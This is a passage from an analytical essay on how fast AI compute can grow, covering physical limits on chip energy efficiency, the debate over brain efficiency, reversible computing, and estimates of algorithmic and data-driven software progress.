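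The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because companies may well be able to pay for power, which is less than a tenth of the total cost, and still run out of willing lenders. How long investors keep paying depends on AI revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, five times its level at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Their combined revenue is less than a tenth of this year's worldwide spending on data centres, though other companies also earn money from those data centres. Spending could keep rising beyond 2028 if revenue continues to grow several-fold a year. If revenue growth falls to an ordinary rate, Nesov's date looks about right.

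If spending on chips levelled off, growth in the world's stock of compute would slow gradually. When sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, all the computing power sold so far is only about 1.67 times the latest year's sales, so another year of sales still adds a lot to the stock. If price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year and nobody retired old chips, the stock would grow 1.84-fold in the first year, 1.64-fold in the second and 1.55-fold in the third, before settling towards 1.4-fold.

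Level spending would also make power easier to find. If efficiency and price-performance improve at similar rates, the same budget buys chips that need about the same amount of power each year, so utilities would have to add a steady number of gigawatts instead of an ever larger one. Level spending alone wouldn't cause the seven-year delay in the stopping case, which requires the total power available to AI to stop growing. The IEA's projections to 2030 instead imply that it will grow 25% a year, and at that rate the slowdown in Koomey's law would delay a hundredfold increase in compute by about two and a half years.

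## How far efficiency can rise before physics stops it

The third premise of the hardware argument is that energy efficiency is near its physical limits. How near depends on the kind of computer. The most careful estimate for CMOS chips is that they could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, which would take 12 to 20 years at the two rates Koomey found. Thermodynamics would allow other kinds of computers to be more than ten thousand times more efficient than that CMOS limit.

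### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit is any physical system with two distinguishable states. Erasing it means putting it into a fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before. Two possibilities become one, which lowers the system's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. At temperature T, that takes heat of

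kT ln 2 ≈ (1.38 × 10^-23) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joule

at a room temperature of 300 kelvin. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has lost information. A NOT gate only swaps 0 and 1, so it loses no information, and Landauer's argument sets no minimum energy for it.

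Moving a bit doesn't require a minimum amount of energy either. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Cooling a computer lowers the limit in proportion to the temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat out into a warm room.

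Purpose-built laboratory devices can get close to the Landauer limit, as the physicist Jess Riedel noted in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020). A working chip can't, because at such low energies random thermal motion would flip its switches too often for it to be reliable. For ordinary digital logic, *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 100 kT per switch, or 4 × 10^-19 joule, which is about 140 times the Landauer limit. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so hardware designed for them could go below that minimum.

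### The limit for CMOS chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many FLOP per joule a CMOS chip could ever achieve. In their model, a chip spends energy on switching transistors and on charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × V²)

They assumed 4-bit numbers, since shorter numbers need less energy, and gave each quantity a range of values that an ideal chip might reach.

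| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joule | earlier estimates for reliable switches |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | the simplest multiplier circuit, plus control circuits |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | at least one wire per switch |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | about five times the spacing between transistors |
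| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farad | today's value, and a tenth of it |
| Supply voltage V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | about 0.7 volts today |

The minimum of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any one time. Real chips need far more circuitry to direct the arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, although many of them serve other number formats.

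At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use about 5 × 10^-17 joule per operation and the wires use about the same, which gives roughly 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. But the quantities could fall anywhere in their ranges, so Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from the ranges many times and calculates the result each time. Its central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. This is lower than the midpoint calculation because the energy used by the transistors and the wires adds together, so a high value for either one is enough to make efficiency low.

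Ho and colleagues then divided the result by 16 to convert it from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers, because a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as much circuitry as a 4-bit one. This gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. They estimate a 50% chance that progress stops before that point. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, and their summary gives the remaining improvement as 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

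Much of this room for improvement depends on lowering the voltage, which chipmakers nearly stopped doing when Dennard scaling failed. Lowering it from 0.7 volts to about 0.24, the middle of the voltage range, would cut the energy that goes into the wires about eightfold. Ho and colleagues think leakage need not prevent this, because FinFETs, a newer type of transistor, leak far less than their predecessors. But they also cite an argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, and their conclusion that leakage is negligible holds only if the voltage doesn't fall too far.

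The chip industry's 2022 roadmap is much less optimistic about the wires. It projects no improvement in their capacitance over 15 years, and a transistor spacing of 38 nanometres and a voltage of 0.6 volts in 2037. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the wires alone would limit a chip to about 11 times the H100's efficiency. These values are forecasts of what companies will achieve, though, not physical limits.

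The estimate also leaves out most of the energy used by memory, because it is based on the length of wires inside the arithmetic unit. According to Ho and colleagues, reading a 16-bit number from ordinary memory takes about 500 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. The practical ceiling is therefore lower for work that rarely reuses data, such as writing an answer for a single user.

### How much of the margin newer chips have used

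At 16 bits, newer chips have used very little of the 207-fold margin. Nvidia's B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which leaves a factor of about 130. The company's later chips are slightly less efficient than the B200 in that format. The next table shows the same conversion for shorter numbers.

| Number format | Estimated CMOS ceiling, trillion FLOP per joule | Best Nvidia chip so far, trillion FLOP per joule | Room left |
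|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 290 | 2.25 (B200) | 130× |
| FP8 | 1,200 | 7.6 (Rubin) | 155× |
| FP4 | 4,700 | 15.2 (Rubin) | 310× |

Efficiency can rise further at 4 bits than at 16 because chips have gained less from lower precision than the model allows. In the model, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy per operation 16-fold. The same change cuts it fourfold on the B200 and about ninefold on Rubin.

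Some researchers believe the ceiling is much closer. In *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) write that Koomey's trend is flattening as chips approach a CMOS floor of about 10^-13 joule per operation. They cite Ho and colleagues, among others, for that figure, but Ho and colleagues' central estimate for a 16-bit operation is about 30 times lower. Rubin's advertised FP4 speed implies that it already uses less than 0.7 × 10^-13 joule per operation. Either the floor applies only to numbers with more bits, or it includes energy used for more than arithmetic, or chips are already below it.

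### Why other estimates range from a thousand to three million

In *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, hippke's estimate that chips were about a thousand times above the Landauer limit was for a single transistor. A transistor made with the 5-nanometre process of 2020 used 1,175 times as much energy as the limit each time it switched. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publishers call a rough research note, found that the chips of 2025 were about three million times above the same limit.

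Forethought, a research group, counted whole operations instead of switches. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it has to erase at least 8 bits. Forethought rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. If each erasure used only the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit, a computer could perform about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13, which leaves roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude of possible improvement.

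The H100 shows how both figures can be right. It uses about 7 × 10^-13 joule per 16-bit operation, or 250 million times the Landauer limit. At 1,175 times the limit per switch, that is enough energy for about 210,000 switches, whereas Forethought's ideal computer erases only about ten bits per operation. Most of the H100's energy probably goes into charging wires and moving data, but the chip also switches far more transistors than the arithmetic requires. A commenter on hippke's post noticed the discrepancy and calculated from the PlayStation 5's power consumption that hippke's figure implied about a million bit erasures per FLOP, which seemed "a bit excessive".

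Hippke's 1,175 is therefore the factor by which a chip's efficiency could rise if every switch became ideal and nothing else changed. Reliable digital logic would gain less from better switches, because it needs about 100 kT per switch, which is only about eight times below the 2020 transistor. Most of the remaining improvement has to come from shorter wires and fewer switches per operation. Forethought's figure is based on the best possible result on all of these at once, which no CMOS chip could achieve. For CMOS, Forethought uses Ho and colleagues' estimate of about two orders of magnitude, and it expects software to have far more room for improvement than chips.

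The gap looks even wider when measured per token. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that logic gates use 10^3 to 10^6 times the Landauer limit per switch, while whole AI systems use 10^19 to 10^20 times the limit per token, mainly because a token takes about a trillion FLOP. The per-token figure partly reflects the size of today's language models, so a smaller model that did the same job would reduce it without any change to the chip. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also warns that bit operations and FLOP can be compared only qualitatively.

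### Years to the ceiling

A 207-fold improvement is about 7.7 doublings. The table shows how long that would take from the H100's release in 2022, and how long it would take to reach the low and high ends of Ho and colleagues' range.

| Rate of improvement | 50-fold | 207-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law after 2000 (doubling every 2.6 years) | 15 years | 20 years | 26 years |
| Leading AI chips (40% a year) | 12 years | 16 years | 21 years |
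| Original Koomey's law (doubling every 1.57 years) | 9 years | 12 years | 16 years |

The central estimates have efficiency reaching its limit in about 2042, 2038 or 2034, depending on how fast it grows. Nvidia's FP8 efficiency has grown about 28% a year since 2022, close to the slowest of the three rates, so the early 2040s look most likely if that pace continues. Progress would probably slow before then, since engineers tend to take the easiest gains first.

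The first and third premises of the hardware argument partly conflict. If AI chips share the slowdown in Koomey's law, their efficiency should take longer to reach its physical limits.

The limit on efficiency wouldn't by itself prevent training runs much larger than today's. If Grok 3's data centre had used the same power for the same time at 207 times the efficiency, it would have performed about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as the largest known training run. Ho and colleagues calculated that a year-long run with as much energy as the world used in 2021 could perform about 10^35 FLOP, roughly ten billion times as much as GPT-4's training. They don't suggest that anyone would use this much energy for a training run.

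At a given price of electricity, the ceiling sets a minimum price for computing, however cheap hardware becomes. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip at the ceiling would perform about 10^22 FLOP for each dollar of electricity. Training a model as large as Grok 4 would then use about $50,000 of electricity, assuming the chips ran at full speed and nothing else in the building used power.

### Whether the brain is already near the limit

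Jacob Cannell, another LessWrong writer, used thermodynamics to argue against a sudden takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. If so, AI hardware that matched the brain's efficiency could still become a million times more efficient. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that this would take perhaps two decades at ordinary rates, and that an intelligence explosion could make it happen much faster. But if the brain is already close to the practical limits, most of the possible improvement will have happened by the time AI matches it, and takeoff has to be slower.

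Cannell's argument that the brain is close to the physical limit of efficiency has three parts. First, a reliable bit needs about 50 times the Landauer limit, because bits that use less energy flip too often. Second, Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and counted the energy of one bit for every tile a signal crosses. This predicts about 10^-13 joule to send a bit one millimetre, or a tenth of that with heavy error correction, and wires on real chips use about that much. Third, a synapse, the connection between two brain cells, acts like an analogue multiplier and needs about 100,000 charged particles to reach 8-bit precision. Together these energy needs come to something like one or two watts at most, while the brain uses about ten, so Cannell concluded that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit.

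*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each part of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but in principle a computer can recover all of that energy except kT ln 2 instead of turning it into heat. Moving a bit along a wire doesn't erase any information. A digital 8-bit multiplication could use almost 20,000 times less energy than Cannell's analogue one. The limits Cannell describes are therefore engineering limits, and future inventors might get around them.

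Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which do turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. His argument sounds much weaker with that qualification, because the limit then comes from current designs rather than from thermodynamics.

The model of wires was itself flawed. One commenter calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable loses about 0.05 × 10^-15 joule per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than Cannell's minimum. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who writes about AI, pointed out that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same time, so no part of the wire copies a bit from its neighbour. The organiser of a prize for checking Cannell's claims was at first unconvinced by DaemonicSigil's reply. But in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser gave awards to DaemonicSigil,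 Byrnes and Ege Erdil, one of the three researchers behind the CMOS estimate, and reported having become "much more skeptical" of Cannell's view. The organiser judged the contest as a layman, so the verdict is weaker evidence than the cable calculation.

Measurements of living brains also suggest a large gap between their energy use and the Landauer limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a study of blowflies in which processing one bit of visual information took about 5 × 10^-14 joule, around 17 million times the limit. Riedel also thought it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near the limit. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, concluded instead that the brain's power use for computing and communication is only 1.26 times the limit. But their result depends on a model in which the brain does as much computing as 78,000 modern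 GPUs, whereas Cannell thought a single GPU was roughly comparable.

Cannell's estimates for ordinary chips hold up better than the theory behind them. He thought the GPUs of 2021 could become 10 to 100 times more efficient before reaching their practical limits. Ho and colleagues, using a different method, put the figure at about 200 times for the H100. Neither estimate leaves room for scenarios that rely on a millionfold improvement in conventional hardware.

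But most takeoff scenarios don't rely on it. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* objected that AI first needs algorithms as capable as the brain's, and that hardware as efficient as the brain can come later or not at all. Others told Cannell that AI companies could make more GPUs. Cannell answered that this takes time, and that Nvidia wasn't yet making a million high-end GPUs a year. Since then, Broadcom alone has shipped computing power equal to 2 million H100s in one quarter. That expansion took years, so it doesn't refute Cannell's claim that AI can't improve vastly within days. But the claim depends on how long factories take to build, not on how efficient brains are.

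### Ways past CMOS

Ho and colleagues' efficiency limit applies only to digital chips that store data as electric charge, keep memory separate from the processor and turn the energy used in each switching operation into heat. Engineers have built alternatives to each of these features, though none is close to replacing GPUs.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by placing memory next to the circuits that use it, or by calculating inside the memory. Many also send signals only when something changes. Katti and colleagues compare several of these chips with the H100.

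| Chip | Type | Trillion operations per joule | Total speed, trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | digital, brain-like signals | 15 | 34 |
| SpiNNaker2 | digital, brain-like signals | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| IBM HERMES | analogue, calculates in memory | 2.5 to 9.8 | 16 to 63 |
| Nvidia H100 | GPU | 5.65 | 3,958 |

The H100's figure relies on sparsity and halves without it. Loihi 2 is therefore about five times as efficient as an H100 that doesn't skip zeros, but Nvidia now advertises about the same efficiency for Rubin in FP4. These comparisons are rough because the operations aren't equivalent. One promising sign is that SpiNNaker2 beats the H100 with 22-nanometre technology, several generations older than Nvidia's. But networks that use brain-like signals are hard to train, and analogue memory cells vary from one to the next. Katti and colleagues don't expect such chips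 to work alongside GPUs in data centres soon, and see a better market in robots and sensors.

Optical computing and communication use light instead of electric charge. Data centres already send data between racks through optical fibre, which loses little energy over long distances. Cannell argues that this advantage disappears inside a chip, because light has a wavelength about a thousand times that of the electrons there, which makes optical parts too large to replace the shortest wires. DaemonicSigil agreed about light but thought Cannell had dismissed superconducting wires too quickly.

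Only reversible computing could get below the Landauer limit. A reversible chip keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it can undo intermediate results instead of erasing them. It also changes its voltages gradually, a technique called adiabatic switching, and recovers part of the energy after each change. Superconducting circuits have gone furthest in this direction. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 demonstration of an 8-bit adder that lost only 24 kT per junction, though this figure excludes the energy needed to refrigerate the circuit.

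The nearest thing to a practical reversible chip is Ice River, which the British startup Vaire Computing tested in August 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. Science News' *Low power, high tech* reports that it used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip for the same computations. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for its adder, which amounts to the same saving. That is half a doubling of efficiency, or a little over a year of progress at the slower pace of Koomey's law. The chip is very simple, with only adders and shift registers made with 22-nanometre technology. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit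 to recycle 50% of energy* that the next chip would aim for competitive performance.

Experts disagree about the prospects for reversible computing. Sandia National Laboratories considers it necessary for continued progress once the easier efficiency gains run out. The physicist David Wolpert was far more doubtful in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), and reported that statistical physicists regard it as a non-starter.

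Cost is another obstacle to reversible chips. Earley told FirstPrinciples that running such a chip at half speed cuts its power to a quarter, so twice as many chips can do the same work for half the electricity. At today's prices, the extra chips would cost far more than the electricity they save. If electricity is 9% of the cost of computing and hardware is the other 91%, doubling the hardware to halve the electricity raises the total by about 87%. The trade is worthwhile only where power is much scarcer than chips, or once chips are so cheap that electricity is the main expense.

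## What better software adds on the same hardware

Each year, developers need several times less compute to train a model of a given ability, because their algorithms and training data keep improving. Chips did not improve that fast even at the original pace of Koomey's law. The fourth premise of the hardware argument, that software gains depend on hardware and so can't make up for slow chips, is partly true. Some of the largest algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, while others, especially those from better data, also appear in small ones.

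### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better software, measured against an earlier method. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later can reach the same test score with a third of that compute. A new run of 10^25 FLOP then counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, because the old methods would have needed that much to match it. If the developer also uses five times as much physical compute, effective compute rises fifteenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in hardware, spending and algorithms this way to get a deliberately conservative estimate of about tenfold growth a year.

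If software really improves threefold a year regardless of hardware, the slowdown in Koomey's law matters less. With physical compute growing fivefold a year and no software gains, five years at the slower pace would set a developer back by about six and a half months. With the software gains, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year, and the delay would be about four months.

A single multiplier can mislead, though. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that algorithms may improve more at some scales than at others, and that better software may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it makes new ones possible.

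### How fast software improves

The simplest way to measure software progress is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with record-low compute, and see how fast the record fell. With few models, the estimate can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

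Statistical models use more of the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one ability score for each of 179 models. They then fitted

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much ability rises with compute and b is the quality of the software. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

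e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

Forecasters have often used an older, lower figure from Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14), or fell roughly threefold a year. That estimate covers only pre-training, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Most later estimates are higher, as the table shows. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, measures how quickly developers can match an ability that some model already has. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess that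 includes post-training, when developers later teach the model to follow instructions and reason.

| Source | Less compute needed each year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64×, with later data | Pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | Mostly pre-training |
| MIRI, 2025 | 60×, though the author's overall guess is 20× | 2–200× for the overall guess | Matching existing abilities |
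| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | All training |

These ranges are wide mainly because developers rarely publish their training compute and models soon reach the top score on most tests. The ranges may also not reflect weaknesses in the methods. The 2024 estimate assumed that every company had equally good software on a given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times lower than estimated.

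Some of the measured gain also comes from uncounted compute. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually count only the small model's compute, although someone must train the large model first.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the threefold figure with two similar ones: a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another threefold estimate based on prices. The price estimate is about the cost of running models, not training them, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

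### Gains that need large training runs

Language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, by the 2024 study's method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They took a small modern Transformer, swapped individual features for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform as well. Most of the newer features they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

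They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, but multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicts a 21.7-fold reduction, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes the team hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000.

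The explanation they propose is that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer improved faster as compute increased. At a modest level of performance it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a better level 29 times less. Extending the two curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives

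352 (early Transformers) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The 3.7 is the gain from better balancing a model's size with the amount of data it learns from. Developers followed a 2020 recommendation to spend most extra compute on larger models until a 2022 study found that they should increase size and data equally. That mistake, too, wastes more compute as training runs grow. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain the team could explain.

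In a training run of 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, better software may have improved efficiency by only a factor of 20. Moore's law gives a factor of 32 over ten years, so hardware may have improved faster than software at that scale.

Part of the measured software progress is therefore growth in compute that researchers have counted twice. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows about 63% a year even if nobody invents anything. If compute grew only at the slower pace of Koomey's law, the advantage would grow about 10% a year. A developer who already uses Transformers would lose only the compute itself, since no one at the frontier would otherwise be training an LSTM. But a forecaster who added the historical rate of software progress to slower growth in compute would overestimate future progress.

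The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The largest experiments used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating the curves across four or five orders of magnitude of compute. The earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether new methods made models improve faster with scale, and concluded that the effect was negligible. That test was also weak, because newer models tended to use more compute, which makes the effects of compute and release date hard to separate.

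A more serious limitation is that the switch to Transformers happened only once. Nearly all the leading models of 2023 to 2025 were Transformers, so the switch can't explain the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues measured in that period. Newer methods might also work better at larger scales, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't test any from after 2023.

### Better data and smaller models

Better data accounts for much of the progress that better algorithms don't. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained models that combined each year's public model design with each year's public data set, from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The older data set contained web pages that Reddit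 users had linked to, while the newer one drew on the whole web and used a trained filter to pick out useful text.

These gains didn't require larger training runs, which counts against premise 4, but they may shrink in larger ones. Filtering out bad text helps a small model because its capacity is limited. A large model can learn from almost everything, and strict filtering might leave it with too little text. Patel and Han's largest run used 50 million times less compute than Grok 4, so it can't show whether the gains hold at that scale. They also think many design improvements mattered mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by keeping the runs stable or reducing the memory they needed. The experiment captures almost none of that benefit.

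A comparison at a larger scale also shows gains on fixed compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Epoch AI calculates from this that software improved two- to fivefold a year. If OpenAI used larger models to produce some of the training data, part of that gain came from extra compute.

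For the most capable models, compute seems to have mattered more than better software. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 on a harder version of MMLU. They attribute 80% to 90% of the leading models' performance to training compute. Compute for the best model in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold, while software improvements that developers shared were worth only a factor of 7.5. Below the frontier, the compute a major developer needed for a low passing score fell 50-fold.

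The 5,000-fold increase exaggerates the role of compute because it is measured from one of Meta's Llama models, the best early model in the data, although GPT-4 was already out. Even Grok 4 used only about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4. A 7.5-fold gain from software no longer looks small next to that increase.

### If compute grows more slowly

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of premise 4. In it, ability equals training compute (T) times the quality of algorithms (A) until A reaches T. After that, better algorithms add nothing until compute grows. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, where it stays. Gains from real algorithms are unlikely to stop so abruptly, and developers who couldn't get more compute would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller training runs, as university researchers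 already do.

The effect of slower chips depends on how much software progress would continue despite them. The table shows how long a hundredfold increase in effective compute would take in the earlier case, where power and training time stop growing. The middle row uses the rate Patel and Han measured in small training runs, and the last row uses the 2024 estimate.

| Software gain per year | Slower pace of Koomey's law | Original pace | Delay from the slowdown |
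|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 1.57× | 6.4 years | 5.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 3× | 3.4 years | 3.0 years | 5 months |

Even the modest gain in the middle row removes most of the delay. The slowdown in Koomey's law would hold AI back by many years only if power stopped growing and software progress stopped almost completely. The experiments on data make such a halt in software progress unlikely, at least until developers run out of ways to improve their data.

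Another part of premise 4 is that developers need compute to discover better algorithms. A method that helps mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test, and the reverse happens too. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." With less compute for experiments, developers would miss some good ideas and waste large runs on bad ones.

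### Intelligence per watt

Better software can also reduce the energy needed to run a trained model. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured the efficiency of models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. They divided the share of questions a model answered correctly by the average power its chip drew while answering. For open-ended chat, they counted an answer as correct if another AI model judged it at least as good as a much larger model's answer.

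| | 2023 | 2025 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-OSS-120B | |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Apple M4 Max | |
| Correct answers | 23.2% | 71.3% | 3.1× |
| Average power, implied by the other figures | 293 watts | 171 watts | 1.7× |
| Correct answers per watt | 0.08% | 0.42% | 5.3× |

A 5.3-fold gain in two years means a doubling about every ten months, far faster than Koomey's law. But the measure isn't comparable with computations per joule. The 3.1-fold gain from better models is the ratio of the two models' test scores, and the score can rise by only another factor of 1.4 before reaching 100%. A harder test would give a different ratio for the same two models.

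The 1.7-fold gain from better chips doesn't account for speed. A chip that answers twice as fast at the same power uses half the energy per answer, but scores the same per watt. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured energy per answer instead, the total gain was 18-fold, with chips contributing 5.9-fold and models still 3.1-fold. Hardware therefore contributed more than software by this measure, though less per watt.

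The comparison also covers more than two years of chip progress, since Nvidia's data sheet for the older chip dates from 2019 and Apple's chip came out in 2024. A 5.9-fold improvement over five or six years is about 35% to 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI found for leading AI chips.

All these tests ran one question at a time. Nvidia's B200 produced 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule when it worked on 64 questions together instead of one, an increase about as large as the whole gain from 2023 to 2025. Data centres already group questions, so the figures for personal computers are a poor guide to how quickly data centres' energy use per answer is falling.

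### The falling price of a given ability

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. From April 2024 to late 2025, that cost fell roughly five- to tenfold a year for the models that offered the best value. Earlier research had found declines of 10- to 1,000-fold, but in the price per token. Newer models often use more tokens per question because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and measuring the cost of the whole test accounts for this.

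Some of the decline came from competition and cheaper hardware. To isolate software, the researchers looked at models that anyone can download and run, which sellers can't price much above cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about threefold a year. They compare it with the 3.1-fold gain from better models in *Intelligence per Watt*, but that gain took two years, which is about 1.8-fold a year, and it reflects higher scores rather than lower costs.

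Prices fell fastest for the most advanced abilities. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching a score in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. The researchers suggest that distillation may have lowered prices more in the highest range, in which case part of the saving again depends on someone first training a larger model.

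Cheaper answers haven't reduced spending on the best ones. The cost of running the same tests on new models has stayed level or risen because newer models tend to be larger and reason for longer. Developers have used much of the efficiency gain to make models more capable, which keeps demand for hardware high.

### How much improvement is left

Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 more orders of magnitude, while improvements to CMOS chips could add about two. The estimate starts from a guess that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning. In March 2025, Forethought expected training OpenAI's GPT-6 to take about 10^29 FLOP. If each operation were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would use 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, which leaves five orders of magnitude to gain.

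Software could learn more efficiently than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution didn't find the best possible learning method. Forethought estimates that this adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Each step is weak. The 10^29 FLOP figure is extrapolated from earlier GPT models and is 200 times the compute of the largest known training run. Starting from that run instead would lower the total to between 7 and 13 orders of magnitude. No one knows how useful an operation in a language model is compared with one in a brain, and the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain rest mostly on judgement.

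Taken literally, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would reduce the training of Forethought's GPT-6 to 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under two minutes. With a gain of nine orders of magnitude, it would take a little over a day. Even if software cut the compute needed for an existing ability by that much, a large training run might not gain as much in new abilities. But the limit could be far lower than Forethought thinks and still leave software more room to improve than chips have. If software efficiency tripled every year, even six orders of magnitude would last about 13 years.

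## Whether automated research can outrun its hardware

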